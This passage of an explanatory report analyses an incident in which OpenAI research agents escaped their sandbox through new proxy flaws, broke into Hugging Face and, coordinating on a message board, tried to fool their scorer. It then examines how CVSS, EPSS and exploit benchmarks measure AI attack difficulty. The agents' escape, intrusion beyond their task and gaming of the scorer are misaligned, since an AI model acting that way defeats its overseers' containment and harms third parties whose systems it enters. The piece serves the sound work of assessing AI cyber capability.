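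Tens of thousands of agents with weeks of practice and so many easy ways in could break in without exceptional hacking skill. On this view, the incident mostly shows that a moderately skilled system can break in when it is left running continuously without supervision.

### Where the two readings conflict

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly talking about different stages of the incident. The noise, the exposed tokens and the missed alert all concern the attack on Hugging Face, whereas the agents got out of the sandbox through new vulnerabilities in the proxy. Most of the sceptics were writing or speaking before OpenAI had said much about those vulnerabilities. The later technical report strengthened both cases, since it revealed more new flaws and more missed warnings.

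Finding the proxy flaws took skill, even though the techniques were old. Most of the new vulnerabilities that human researchers find also belong to classes that are decades old, and the skill lies in finding an instance that the software's maker and all its other users have missed. But knowing the class helps an attacker decide where to look, and a server that fetches things on request is the obvious place to try request forgery. The proxy flaws therefore deserve a higher grade than a published flaw, but probably a lower one than the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found.

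The agents' noisiness is weak evidence of how skilled they were. Nico Waisman of the security firm XBOW pointed out that the agent "simply had no reason to be quiet", since nobody had asked it to be. The noise would be evidence of a limit only if the agents had tried to avoid attention at Hugging Face and failed. Their high failure rate is more informative, because it suggests that they got in by trying many things rather than by seeing at once what would work. But people usually probe unfamiliar systems in the same way, though more slowly.

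The weak defences lower the minimum ability that the Hugging Face break-in demonstrates. OpenAI claims in its technical report that the agents showed they can "successfully attack hardened production environments". The record supports only a weaker claim, that they can get deep into a real company that has decent monitoring, an unusually exposed business and slow alerts over a weekend. This may be no comfort to a security team at an ordinary firm, since many firms would fit a similar description.

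The agents chose the target and the route themselves, but OpenAI had prompted them to pursue advanced exploitation and had trained the main model to persist. Newport is right that this makes the attempt less surprising, but the success is just as impressive, because the agents still had to find the unknown flaws themselves. In later experiments, OpenAI gave models the system prompt and software it uses in ChatGPT, and their tendency to compromise infrastructure during *ExploitGym* fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. As with Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's replays, the prompt changed what the models attempted but presumably not what they could do.

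On balance, the escape from the sandbox does show capability, though the sceptics are right about a good part of what followed. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in a commercial product, which is well beyond anything GPT-5 or Opus 4.5 did in SandboxEscapeBench. How far beyond is unclear without knowing how hard the flaws were to find, how many agents looked for them and how much computation they used.

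### Whether a collective's breach measures one model

METR concluded that the agents on the board reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. For example, they built modified versions of many of the programs they were supposed to attack, and they learned something about the scorer's operation from agents whose runs had already ended. No agent could learn this alone, however skilled, because its run ends before the scorer starts. Some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to get such information for the rest, occasionally under pressure from other agents.

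The agents reached these milestones while trying to fool the scorer, so the milestones don't show that escaping the sandbox required a group. METR adds that it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were without further experiments, and that the agents never found a general way past the scorer in the period it studied. Their teamwork was also patchy. One agent proposed a risky action, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when nobody did. Another admitted that it had accidentally impersonated a fellow agent and set off something it hadn't intended.

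Individual agents made some of the important discoveries. One agent found working Hugging Face tokens on 10 July and the file-reading flaw the next morning, and a different agent was the first to run code on Hugging Face's servers. These discoveries set a fairly high minimum for the research model's capability, though only for a copy that could read the notes of hundreds of others. The incident sets a much lower minimum for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its agents used exposed credentials, read some private data and reproduced an exploit that another agent had developed. When one of them tried to go further, Hugging Face's systems blocked it. OpenAI doesn't credit GPT-5.6 Sol with finding any of the new flaws. That may only be because so few of the agents ran on it, and Trail of Bits later saw a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.6 find new vulnerabilities by itself.

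Running the same agents again without a message board could separate the model's ability from the group's. Nobody has reported doing this, and it would now be difficult because OpenAI has shut down the research model and restricted access to it. METR couldn't query the model even during the investigation.

METR acknowledges other limits to its work. It studied only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the breaches in May and the kernel exploit on 19 July, and it relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some of the technical details. Its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. There was far too much text for three people to read in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do much of the analysis. METR warns that these AI analysts made mistakes and may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated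 than they were. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it removed the sizes of the agents' budgets, among other things. METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, but outsiders would need the budgets to work out how many resources a breach took.

Estimates of danger should probably be based on what a group of agents can do together, because an attacker with enough money can run thousands of copies of a model and has good reason to let them communicate. But forecasts of a model's abilities mostly rely on benchmarks that test one isolated agent at a time, which can give a very different impression of the model than testing many agents would. For example, the invented model whose agents each have a 0.1% chance of escape would score zero 99.5% of the time in the five runs that SandboxEscapeBench allows per task, but if 1,200 separate agents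 ran, at least one would probably escape.

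## CVSS: what a severity score says about difficulty

How hard OpenAI's agents had to search for new flaws in the proxy is unknown, but publicly disclosed flaws normally have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score is not a difficulty rating, though security bulletins quote it so often that it is easy to mistake for one. For example, one new flaw that the agents found themselves scores 5.3, while the kernel flaw for which they adapted a public exploit scores 7.8.

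CVSS is owned by FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams. It is mainly used to decide which flaws to fix first. For example, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide*, the payment card industry adopted CVSS in 2007 and requires merchants to show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. FIRST warns that the score measures severity and shouldn't be used alone to assess risk. It also doesn't offer the score as a measure of an attacker's skill.

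### The version 3.1 base score

The published scores for the July flaws use version 3.1 of CVSS. Software makers usually publish only the base score, which covers properties of a flaw that stay the same over time and across users. To calculate it, an analyst chooses a value for each of eight metrics, seven of which have numerical weights.

| Metric | What the analyst judges | Values and weights |
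|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Whether another person must do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
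| Confidentiality, integrity and availability | How much the attacker can read, alter or shut down (three separate metrics) | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The eighth metric, scope, records whether the damage crosses a security boundary. FIRST's examples include a flaw in a virtual machine that lets an attacker read or delete files on the host, so many sandbox escapes should count as a change of scope. When scope is unchanged, the formula is:

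exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

base score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place

A flaw with no impact scores 0 no matter how easy it is to exploit. A change of scope raises the weights for low and high required privileges, slightly alters the impact formula and multiplies the total by 1.08, with the result capped at 10.

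When scope is unchanged, exploitability can contribute at most 3.9 points and impact at most 5.9, so damage counts for more than ease of attack. Attack complexity, the metric that sounds most like difficulty, can change the final score by no more than about 1.7 points.

FIRST's working group set the weights by sorting real flaws by severity, then adjusting the formula with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche until the scores roughly matched, accepting errors of up to half a point. The weights don't measure anything attackers do, so a low-complexity attack isn't 1.75 times as easy as a high-complexity one just because its weight is 1.75 times as large (0.77 versus 0.44). The eight metrics also allow 2,592 combinations but at most 101 scores, so very different flaws can get the same score.

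### Scoring the July flaws

CVE-2026-66014 is a weakness in how Artifactory authenticates internal requests. Artifactory is the JFrog product that OpenAI used as its proxy, and JFrog published the CVE on 27 July 2026. The security firm Intruder lists it among the flaws that OpenAI's models exploited, but only in an automated summary that doesn't connect it to any step of the attack.

CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-66014* (2026), from Croatia's national computer emergency team, lists a network attack of low complexity that needs low privileges and no user interaction. Scope is unchanged, and all three kinds of damage are high. The calculation is:

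exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87

base score = 8.71, rounded up to 8.8

If the attacker needs no privileges, 0.85 replaces 0.62 in the first line. Exploitability rises to 3.89 and the total to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. The published scores differ in the same way, with Intruder giving 9.8, while CERT.hr and *CVE-2026-66014* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, give 8.8. JFrog rates the flaw High, the label for scores from 7.0 to 8.9, so it evidently agrees with the lower score.

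For CVE-2026-53362, the kernel flaw, SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-53362* gives a score of 7.8 without the metric values behind it. The usual values for a flaw that lets an ordinary user take over a machine are a local attack, low complexity, low privileges, no user interaction, unchanged scope and high damage of all three kinds. They produce the right number:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 1.83

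base score = 1.83 + 5.87 = 7.70, rounded up to 7.8

If those are the values, the score leaves out what made the flaw useful for escaping a sandbox. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* warned on 23 July that an ordinary user inside a container could gain full control of the host. Counting that as a change of scope would raise the score to 8.8. But also rating the complexity as high would bring it back to 7.8, so the published score isn't enough to tell which values the analyst chose.

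OpenAI identifies the third flaw, CVE-2026-66384, as the new one its agents exploited on 9 July, in how the proxy stored container images. Intruder's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) lists a network attack of high complexity that needs low privileges and no user interaction. The only damage is to integrity, because the flaw lets an attacker write data where it doesn't belong:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 1.62

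impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

base score = 5.22, rounded up to 5.3

| Flaw | Status in July 2026 | Exploitability | Impact | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-66014, if the attacker needs no privileges | New | 3.9 | 5.9 | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-66014, if the attacker needs low privileges | New | 2.8 | 5.9 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-53362 (assumed values) | Public, with an exploit | 1.8 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
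| CVE-2026-66384 | New | 1.6 | 3.6 | 5.3 |

The known flaw ranks between the two new ones, so the ranking doesn't follow novelty. Two other entries in JFrog's advisories closely match OpenAI's descriptions of the new flaws its agents used on 26 June and 13 July. JFrog rates both High, the same label as the kernel flaw.

About two-thirds of the gap between 5.3 and 8.8 comes from the difference in damage. The rest comes from attack complexity, which lowers the score of a flaw that is harder to exploit. This makes sense for someone deciding what to fix, since fewer attackers will manage a hard attack. But a breach through a harder flaw is better evidence of ability, so grading agents by CVSS scores would count attack complexity in the wrong direction.

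### Discovery and low complexity

The scores ignore novelty mainly because of an assumption in the specification. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker "has already located and identified the vulnerability", and says they need not consider how. That suits defenders, because any attacker can read about a flaw once it is public. But when an agent has found a new flaw, the score leaves out how hard it was to find, which is much of what we want to know about the agent.

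Two flaws can therefore have the same score even if one was far harder to find. FIRST's guide gives a score of 7.5 to a web server flaw that reveals the administrator's password in response to a trivial request, which a tester might find in minutes. The OpenBSD crash flaw that Mythos Preview found had gone unnoticed for decades, but it would also score 7.5, with low attack complexity and no privileges required.

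"Low complexity" is misleading for the same reason. In version 3.1 it means that an attacker who knows the flaw can expect repeatable success, even if the flaw took months to find. FIRST also tells analysts to assume that the attacker has advanced knowledge of the target's configuration and default defences. An agent in a sandbox usually has to work these out for itself, and doing so was part of the task in SandboxEscapeBench.

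The guide's method for scoring chains has a similar effect. The analyst combines the easiest exploitability values in the chain with the most damaging impact values. In FIRST's example, one flaw lets a remote attacker run code with limited effects, and another lets a local user take over the machine. By the formula, the flaws score 6.3 and 7.8 separately and 8.8 together, although exploiting both takes more work than exploiting either one alone. Adding steps in the middle would make the attack harder still without necessarily changing the score.

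CVSS also has no metric for how many flaws a product contains, which affects how hard it is to find one. JFrog published 43 Artifactory flaws between 27 July and 28 August 2026, after nine in the previous two and a half years. It rated one of the 43 Critical, 17 High, 23 Medium and two Low. The number of flaws supports the suspicion that new ones in the proxy were fairly plentiful. It doesn't show that they were easy to find, because people may have started searching much harder after the incident, and with much better AI tools.

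### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) splits the old complexity metric in two. Attack complexity now covers only security measures that the attacker must defeat, such as address randomisation, which makes it hard to predict where a program keeps things in memory. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that make an attack harder but aren't security measures, such as a race condition that an attacker may need many attempts to win.

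CVSS 4.0 records a race condition separately from a defence the attacker has to defeat, while version 3.1 puts both under the same heading. Separating them could help in grading agents. The kernel task that GPT-5.5 never solved in SandboxEscapeBench involved a race, and a version 4.0 score could have led a forecaster to ask how well models handle timing. However, a single task is only weak evidence that the separate score would have helped.

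The new metrics still don't measure effort. FIRST states that attack complexity "does not relate to the amount of time or attempts" an attacker needs. It also now tells analysts to assume "perfect knowledge of the vulnerability", so the score still leaves out how hard the vulnerability is to find.

Version 4.0 also drops the scope metric and rates damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems. This should make a sandbox escape easier to recognise, because the harm may be in a different system from the flaw. But adoption has been slow. INCIBE lists the version 4.0 severity of CVE-2026-66014 as pending, and NVD's *CVE-2026-66014 Detail* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, gives no version 4.0 score.

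### Breaches that have no score

Most misconfigurations never get a CVE number, and so get no CVSS score, because the mistake is one operator's and there is no faulty product for others to fix. The live internet connection in the Claude incidents and the management interface that o1-preview found are misconfigurations of this kind, so neither has a score.

FIRST does cover some borderline cases. If an attack works only when software is configured a certain way, analysts should assume that configuration, provided it is reasonable. They should not assume one that deliberately disables security or that the maker has said never to use. They should treat unchanged default login details much like a password built into the software, and so usually score the attack as needing no privileges.

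If someone did score a management interface that was open to anyone on the network and gave full control of the machine behind it, the same rules would give it 9.8. If the analyst counted the step from container to host as a change of scope, the score would be the maximum of 10. One of the easiest breaches on record would then outrank all the flaws in the table above.

Scarfone and Mell's Common Configuration Scoring System adapts the CVSS approach to security settings. It could score an exposed interface or an overprivileged container. But like CVSS, it was designed to help defenders judge severity, so its scores share CVSS's weakness as evidence of an agent's ability.

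New vulnerabilities also have no score when a breach first needs grading. OpenAI's agents exploited CVE-2026-66384 on 9 July, but its record and score didn't appear until 12 August, so anyone grading the breach during those 34 days would have had nothing to look up.

### Predicted and confirmed exploitation

Alongside CVSS, defenders use measures such as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also run by FIRST, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a published flaw within the next 30 days. CraftedSignal's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) lists an EPSS estimate of 0.26% for that flaw, made before the US government confirmed its exploitation. OpenAI's agents had exploited it the month before.

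The example is consistent with the forecast, since an event with a 0.26% chance should happen about once in 385 cases. But it also shows why EPSS, which predicts future attacks, is a poor guide to what agents can do. Attackers may ignore a flaw because few valuable systems have it or because there is an easier way in. An agent confined behind one particular product has much less choice, so it may attack a flaw that nobody else would bother with.

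The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which federal agencies must fix by set dates. CISA (2026) says it adds flaws "based on evidence of active exploitation". *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* (Paganini, 2026) reports that on 27 August the agency added the kernel flaw and CVE-2026-66384, along with a 2023 flaw in the file-sharing software ownCloud that scored 9.8. Agencies had until 30 August to fix the ownCloud and kernel flaws, but until 10 September to fix CVE-2026-66384.

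A flaw's inclusion in CISA's catalogue shows that someone has exploited it, but not how difficult that was. The catalogue also depends on victims and investigators reporting attacks. The University of Wisconsin's notice of 23 July said there were no reports of attackers using the kernel flaw, although OpenAI's agents had used it four days earlier. The catalogue includes both a flaw that the agents discovered and one for which they had a public exploit, so inclusion doesn't show which is better evidence of ability.

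After the listing, SOCRadar showed an EPSS estimate of 1% for each of the two flaws. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-66384* ranked that flaw above only 45% of all scored flaws, so more than half had at least as high a predicted chance of exploitation.

CISA also publishes assessments under Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which helps organisations decide how urgently to act. CISA answers three questions rather than giving an overall number: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or has published a demonstration, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and whether success would give partial or total control of the vulnerable component. For CVE-2026-66384 the answers were none, no and partial. The first answer was still "none" after CISA had put the flaw on its exploited list, presumably because nobody had updated it.

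The most relevant question for grading agents is whether an attacker could automate every stage, from finding targets to exploiting them. An agent shows little by doing what a fixed script could do. If the attack can't be scripted, the agent probably had to adapt to its target, so the "no" for CVE-2026-66384 counts slightly in the agents' favour. But CISA was presumably asking whether criminals could attack many systems at once, and the answer may be "no" simply because an attack needs a login.

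### How far scorers agree

The disagreement over CVE-2026-66014 is an example of a common problem. The one-sentence public description refers to "specific conditions" but doesn't mention whether the attacker must already have a login. The choice of value for a single metric raised the score by a full point, from High to Critical.

Anonymous access may explain the difference. ToolsLib (2026) reports that, according to JFrog's release notes, attackers could chain several of the July flaws into a critical attack where anonymous access is switched on. An analyst might therefore decide that an attacker needs no privileges. But JFrog leaves anonymous access off by default and doesn't recommend it for production, so another analyst could reasonably set that case aside.

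The apparently settled score of 5.3 for CVE-2026-66384 is also open to question. JFrog's description of the flaw also mentions specific conditions, in this case in how a repository is set up. If those are only a matter of configuration, FIRST's rule is to assume that the attacker's target has them, so complexity should probably be low, which would make the score 6.5. CraftedSignal labels the flaw low, medium and critical in different parts of the same bulletin.

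Surveys suggest that such differences are common. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024) and found that they scored particular metrics inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. When 59 of them rated the same flaws again in a follow-up, 68% gave different severity ratings. A one-point difference between the scores of two breaches may therefore reflect the scorer as much as the flaws.

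CVSS is also a weak predictor of exploitation. Testing how well it predicts exploitation requires comparing exploited flaws with unexploited ones, so the scores of the three flaws that CISA added on 27 August (5.3, 7.8 and 9.8) aren't enough. Allodi and Massacci (2014) made that comparison for an earlier version of CVSS in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*. They found that fixing a flaw just because it had a high score was no better than choosing flaws at random. A public demonstration exploit was a significantly better sign of risk, and inclusion in exploit kits sold on the black market was better still.

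That result is about risk, but it also helps with grading how hard a breach was. Ready-made exploits make attacks more likely partly because less skilled attackers can use them. Whether such an exploit existed is therefore one of the most useful facts about a breach, and the base score doesn't include it.

### What a grader of breaches could still use

A grader should look at the separate metric values and ignore the total. The grader can discard the impact values first, because the damage a flaw allows has no fixed relation to the skill needed to exploit it.

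The attack vector and required privileges are useful only when compared with the access the agent already had. The kernel flaw scores lower because the attacker must be on the machine, but an agent that has already broken into a container there has met that condition. A login requirement did not make a flaw harder for OpenAI's agents to exploit while they had a shared login. For an agent that already has a login, the two versions of CVE-2026-66014 are equally difficult, despite scores of 8.8 and 9.8. CVSS has optional environmental metrics that let an organisation adjust the values for its own systems, and a company testing agents could use them to describe its sandbox.

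The complexity metrics are more informative, especially in version 4.0, because they record whether the agent had to defeat a defence or win a race condition. They are too coarse to rank exploits on their own, but they could explain why an agent that reliably exploits one kernel flaw keeps failing on another.

The most useful part of CVSS for judging difficulty may be exploit code maturity, an optional metric in version 3.1 that few publishers fill in. It multiplies the base score by a factor that ranges from 0.91, when no working exploit exists, to 1, when a reliable one is widely available. A grader should treat a lower value as a sign of a harder breach, because an agent with less public help had to do more of the work itself. The grader must also use the value that applied on the day of the breach.

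On 9 July nobody outside the group of agents had an exploit for CVE-2026-66384, which would have reduced its score from 5.3 to 4.9. The kernel flaw had been public for 15 days when the agents used it on 19 July, and a demonstration exploit was available. FIRST's middle category, proof of concept, covers code that "may require substantial modification by a skilled attacker", which fits what the agents did. Applying that category would reduce the kernel flaw's score from 7.8 to 7.4. The kernel flaw still scores much higher after these adjustments, but the categories used to make them correctly show that the agents had help only with the kernel exploit.

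## Time, money and success rates: research on exploit difficulty

A CVSS score can record whether an exploit was already public, but not how much work it takes to build one. Researchers have measured some of that work directly, first in people and, since 2024, in AI agents. An attacker may have to find a flaw, build a working exploit for it, or adapt an exploit that someone else has published. An agent can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

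### How long exploits took people

The best data on human exploit development come from the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016, obtained from an unnamed research group. After finding an exploitable flaw, the group took a median of 22 days to develop a fully working exploit. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, and 40% were still unknown to the public, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017).

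The 22 days cover only building the exploit, because the count started after the group found the flaw. The figure measures calendar days rather than hours of work, and it comes from one skilled group.

The study also looked at how often two parties find the same flaw. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reported that this is rare, and Ablon and Bogart put the rate at about 5.7% a year. A low rate could mean that the flaws were very hard to find, but we would also expect one if flaws were plentiful. For example, if a program has 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and two groups each find 50 of them at random, they will have on average only 2.5 in common, or 5% of what each group found.

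A flaw's age is a similarly ambiguous sign of how hard it was to find. Anthropic reports that many of the flaws Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old, but a flaw can survive that long because it is subtle or because nobody looked for it.

For known flaws, the usual measure of how quickly humans can build an exploit is the time between the release of a patch and the appearance of an exploit. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 known vulnerabilities took attackers a month or more to exploit. They also mention WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. WannaCry is a poor example of how long exploits take to build, because its makers only had to adapt an exploit that the US National Security Agency had already written and an unknown group had leaked about a month before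 the attack.

Adapting a public exploit is the least measured of these tasks. SandboxEscapeBench comes closest to measuring it, since every weakness in it had a public exploit, but its figures for how long a human would take are one expert's estimates.

### What exploit prices measure

Brokers buy zero-day exploits and resell them, mostly to governments, and a few have published what they pay. In September 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner, and up to $2 million for the iPhone equivalent. It offered up to $200,000 for an escape from VMware's ESXi, a widely used hypervisor, and up to $80,000 for a flaw that would let an ordinary Windows user take control of the machine.

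The phone exploit cost more than ten times as much as the hypervisor escape, partly because of labour. Phone makers have added many defences, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over a phone, and each flaw needs its own exploit. But escaping a hypervisor is also specialised work, and part of the gap reflects demand. Intelligence agencies and police forces want to read people's phones, while far fewer buyers need to get out of a virtual machine.

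Supply also affects prices. Until that month Zerodium had always paid more for iPhone exploits than for Android ones, and its founder attributed the change to a flood of iPhone exploits on the market. In May 2020 the company stopped buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for a few months because it was getting too many. The work needed to build one can't have changed much in so short a time. Ablon and Bogart likewise concluded that labour accounts for little of a zero-day exploit's price, compared with its scarcity and its value to the buyer.

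A bounty for exploiting known flaws is closer to a price for labour, because the buyer isn't also paying for a secret. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a given flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in its Chrome browser, even if the flaw is already public. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 41 such flaws.

### Four benchmarks with different starting points

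*ExploitBench* is one of four large tests of AI agents that differ in how much help the agent gets and what result it must produce. People often quote the four together as if they measured the same skill. The descriptions of CyberGym and CVE-Bench here follow Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress.

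| Benchmark | Real flaws | What the agent starts with | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 in open-source software | A description of the flaw | A crash |
| *ExploitGym* | 898 in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | The source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | Its own code running with forbidden privileges |
| *ExploitBench* | 41 in V8 | A description and the patch | As many as possible of 16 stages, up to running its own code |
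| CVE-Bench, as OpenAI runs it | 34 web applications | No description and no source code | One of eight kinds of damage |

CyberGym tasks end with a crash, which is where *ExploitGym* starts. Crashing a program shows that an agent understands the flaw and can reach it, but taking control of the program usually takes much more work. The leading models have nearly reached the maximum possible score on CyberGym. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of its descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and models can crash more than 95% of the programs when any crash counts.

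*ExploitBench* best shows where models get stuck. Lee and Brumley kept V8's normal defences on, gave each model 300 turns per attempt and three attempts per flaw, and checked every stage automatically. The table shows on how many of the 41 flaws each model reached each stage at least once.

| Stage | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 40 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
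| Triggered the flaw | 5 | 24 | 27 | 37 |
| Controlled memory inside the engine's own sandbox | 0 | 12 | 13 | 35 |
| Reached memory outside that sandbox | 0 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Ran its own code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Mythos Preview succeeded on 1.4 times as many flaws as GPT-5.5 at the second stage, 2.7 times as many at the third, and more than 10 times as many at the fourth. All the flaws were public and both models had the patch, so every success in the table would get the same grade, "known vulnerability". Yet the two models differed little in how often they triggered a flaw and greatly in how often they got out of the engine's sandbox.

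The kind of flaw also mattered, but mainly for the weaker models. They made the most progress with flaws in which V8 confuses one type of data with another while running WebAssembly, a compact format for programs on the web. They made almost no progress with flaws in the compiler, where an attacker has to reason about several rounds of optimisation and their timing. Mythos Preview succeeded with both kinds.

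Within a few months, a later model scored 100% on the benchmark, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or V8 may have become harder to exploit. In either case, the model's ability to exploit known V8 flaws depends heavily on how long they have been known.

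### ExploitGym and its unknown ceiling

Wang and colleagues withheld the patch for each *ExploitGym* flaw by default and gave each agent one two-hour attempt. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17% of the total) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%).

Those runs had the standard defences switched off. When Wang and colleagues switched them on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved, Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120. The defences stopped most of the exploits and widened Mythos Preview's lead from 1.3 times as many successes as GPT-5.5 to about twice as many. Readers of a breach report therefore need to know which defences were active to judge how hard the breach was.

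Scores have since risen quickly. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports scores of 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that OpenAI released in November, and 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Astra, the model GPT-6 Cyber is based on, scored 42.4%, according to noze. OpenAI may have allowed its models more time than Wang and colleagues did. Extra time helped Mythos Preview, but Claude Opus 4.6 made nearly all of its solves in the first 30 minutes.

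The highest possible score is unknown, because many flaws can crash a program but can't give an attacker control, and Wang and colleagues don't have a reference exploit for every task. They told Epoch AI they thought 60–70% of the flaws were exploitable with the defences off. That may be too low, since OpenAI's models had solved 78% of the tasks (all but 198) at least once by the summer, though some of those solutions may have used a different flaw from the intended one. If the highest possible score is between 60% and 78%, GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% would be between 62% and 81% of that maximum.

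Failure is also harder to interpret when a task may be impossible. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged a flaw unexploitable. In perhaps a third of the tasks, that judgement would have been correct, and stopping would have shown skill.

### What an exploit costs an agent

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured the step from crash to exploit most directly, by recording the time and cost of each separately. They gave models 21 recent Windows kernel patches, without source code, and asked first for a crash and then for full control of the machine. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 18 flaws within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. It produced full exploits for eight, for $15,700. On average, a crash cost about $120 and an exploit about $2,000, or 16 times as much.

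On Windows, the other models managed only the easier step of causing a crash. Claude Opus 4.8 crashed it through 15 of the flaws, nearly as many as Mythos Preview, but never gained control. The results for 18 Firefox patches were similar. Mythos Preview produced 14 crashes and eight exploits, while Opus 4.8 produced 11 crashes and two exploits. Mythos Preview had its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight within roughly 12 hours. These exploits targeted the browser's JavaScript engine running by itself, so a real attacker would have had more to do, but the times are still far shorter than Mandiant's figure of a month or more.

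Microsoft's predictions did not match these results well. It had rated exploitation as unlikely or less likely for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws. Mythos Preview triggered crashes with 13 of those 14, and took control of the machine through one that Microsoft had placed in its lowest category. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft based the ratings on what human researchers can do.

The reported cost of an exploit depends on whether it includes failed runs. In January 2026, the security researcher Heelan (2026) described in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* how GPT-5.2 got past an unusually large set of defences in just over three hours, for about $50. He added that he had been running four agents at once, so the true cost was closer to $150. The difference is larger in *ExploitGym*, where GPT-5.5's successful runs cost an average of $23 each, but the whole benchmark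 cost about $260 per success.

The table applies that correction wherever the published figures allow it.

| Work | Model | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash Windows through a known flaw | Mythos Preview | 18 of 21 | $120 |
| Exploit a known flaw, defences off (*ExploitGym*) | GPT-5.5 | 120 of 898 | $260 |
| Exploit a known V8 flaw, defences on (*ExploitBench*) | Mythos Preview | 18 of 41 | $1,400 |
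| Exploit a known Windows flaw | Mythos Preview | 8 of 21 | $2,000 |
| Find and exploit a flaw in the Linux kernel | OpenAI's cyber model | 948 | $1,280 |

The Linux figures come from November 2026. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run in which agents searched the kernel for flaws, confirmed the ones they found and wrote patches for them. The run cost $1.2 million and found 948 flaws that would let an ordinary user take over a machine. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) gives the cost per flaw.

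OpenAI's agents found and exploited a new Linux flaw for less than Anthropic had paid in June to exploit a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched. The comparison is rough, because the models, their prices and the operating systems differed, and agents can read Linux's source code. But it is evidence against the idea that new flaws are always harder to exploit than known ones.

### The gap between known and new since 2024

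That idea had good support two years earlier. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 15 real vulnerabilities, mostly in web software. The model exploited 87% of them when given the public description of each flaw. Without the descriptions, it exploited one of the 15, or 7%.

The descriptions evidently helped GPT-4 work out how to use flaws as well as find them, although many people took this result to mean that models could use flaws but not find them. Without a description, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in a third of the cases, but it exploited only one of those five. If finding the flaw had been the only obstacle, it should have exploited four or five. The hints in SandboxEscapeBench may also have helped models work out how to use a flaw.

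The gap soon began to close when Zhu and colleagues, in a follow-up study, had a planning agent direct several specialist agents. Without descriptions of the vulnerabilities, this team did several times better than earlier systems. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) notes that neither study tests the steps of building a kernel exploit separately, as its own benchmark does.

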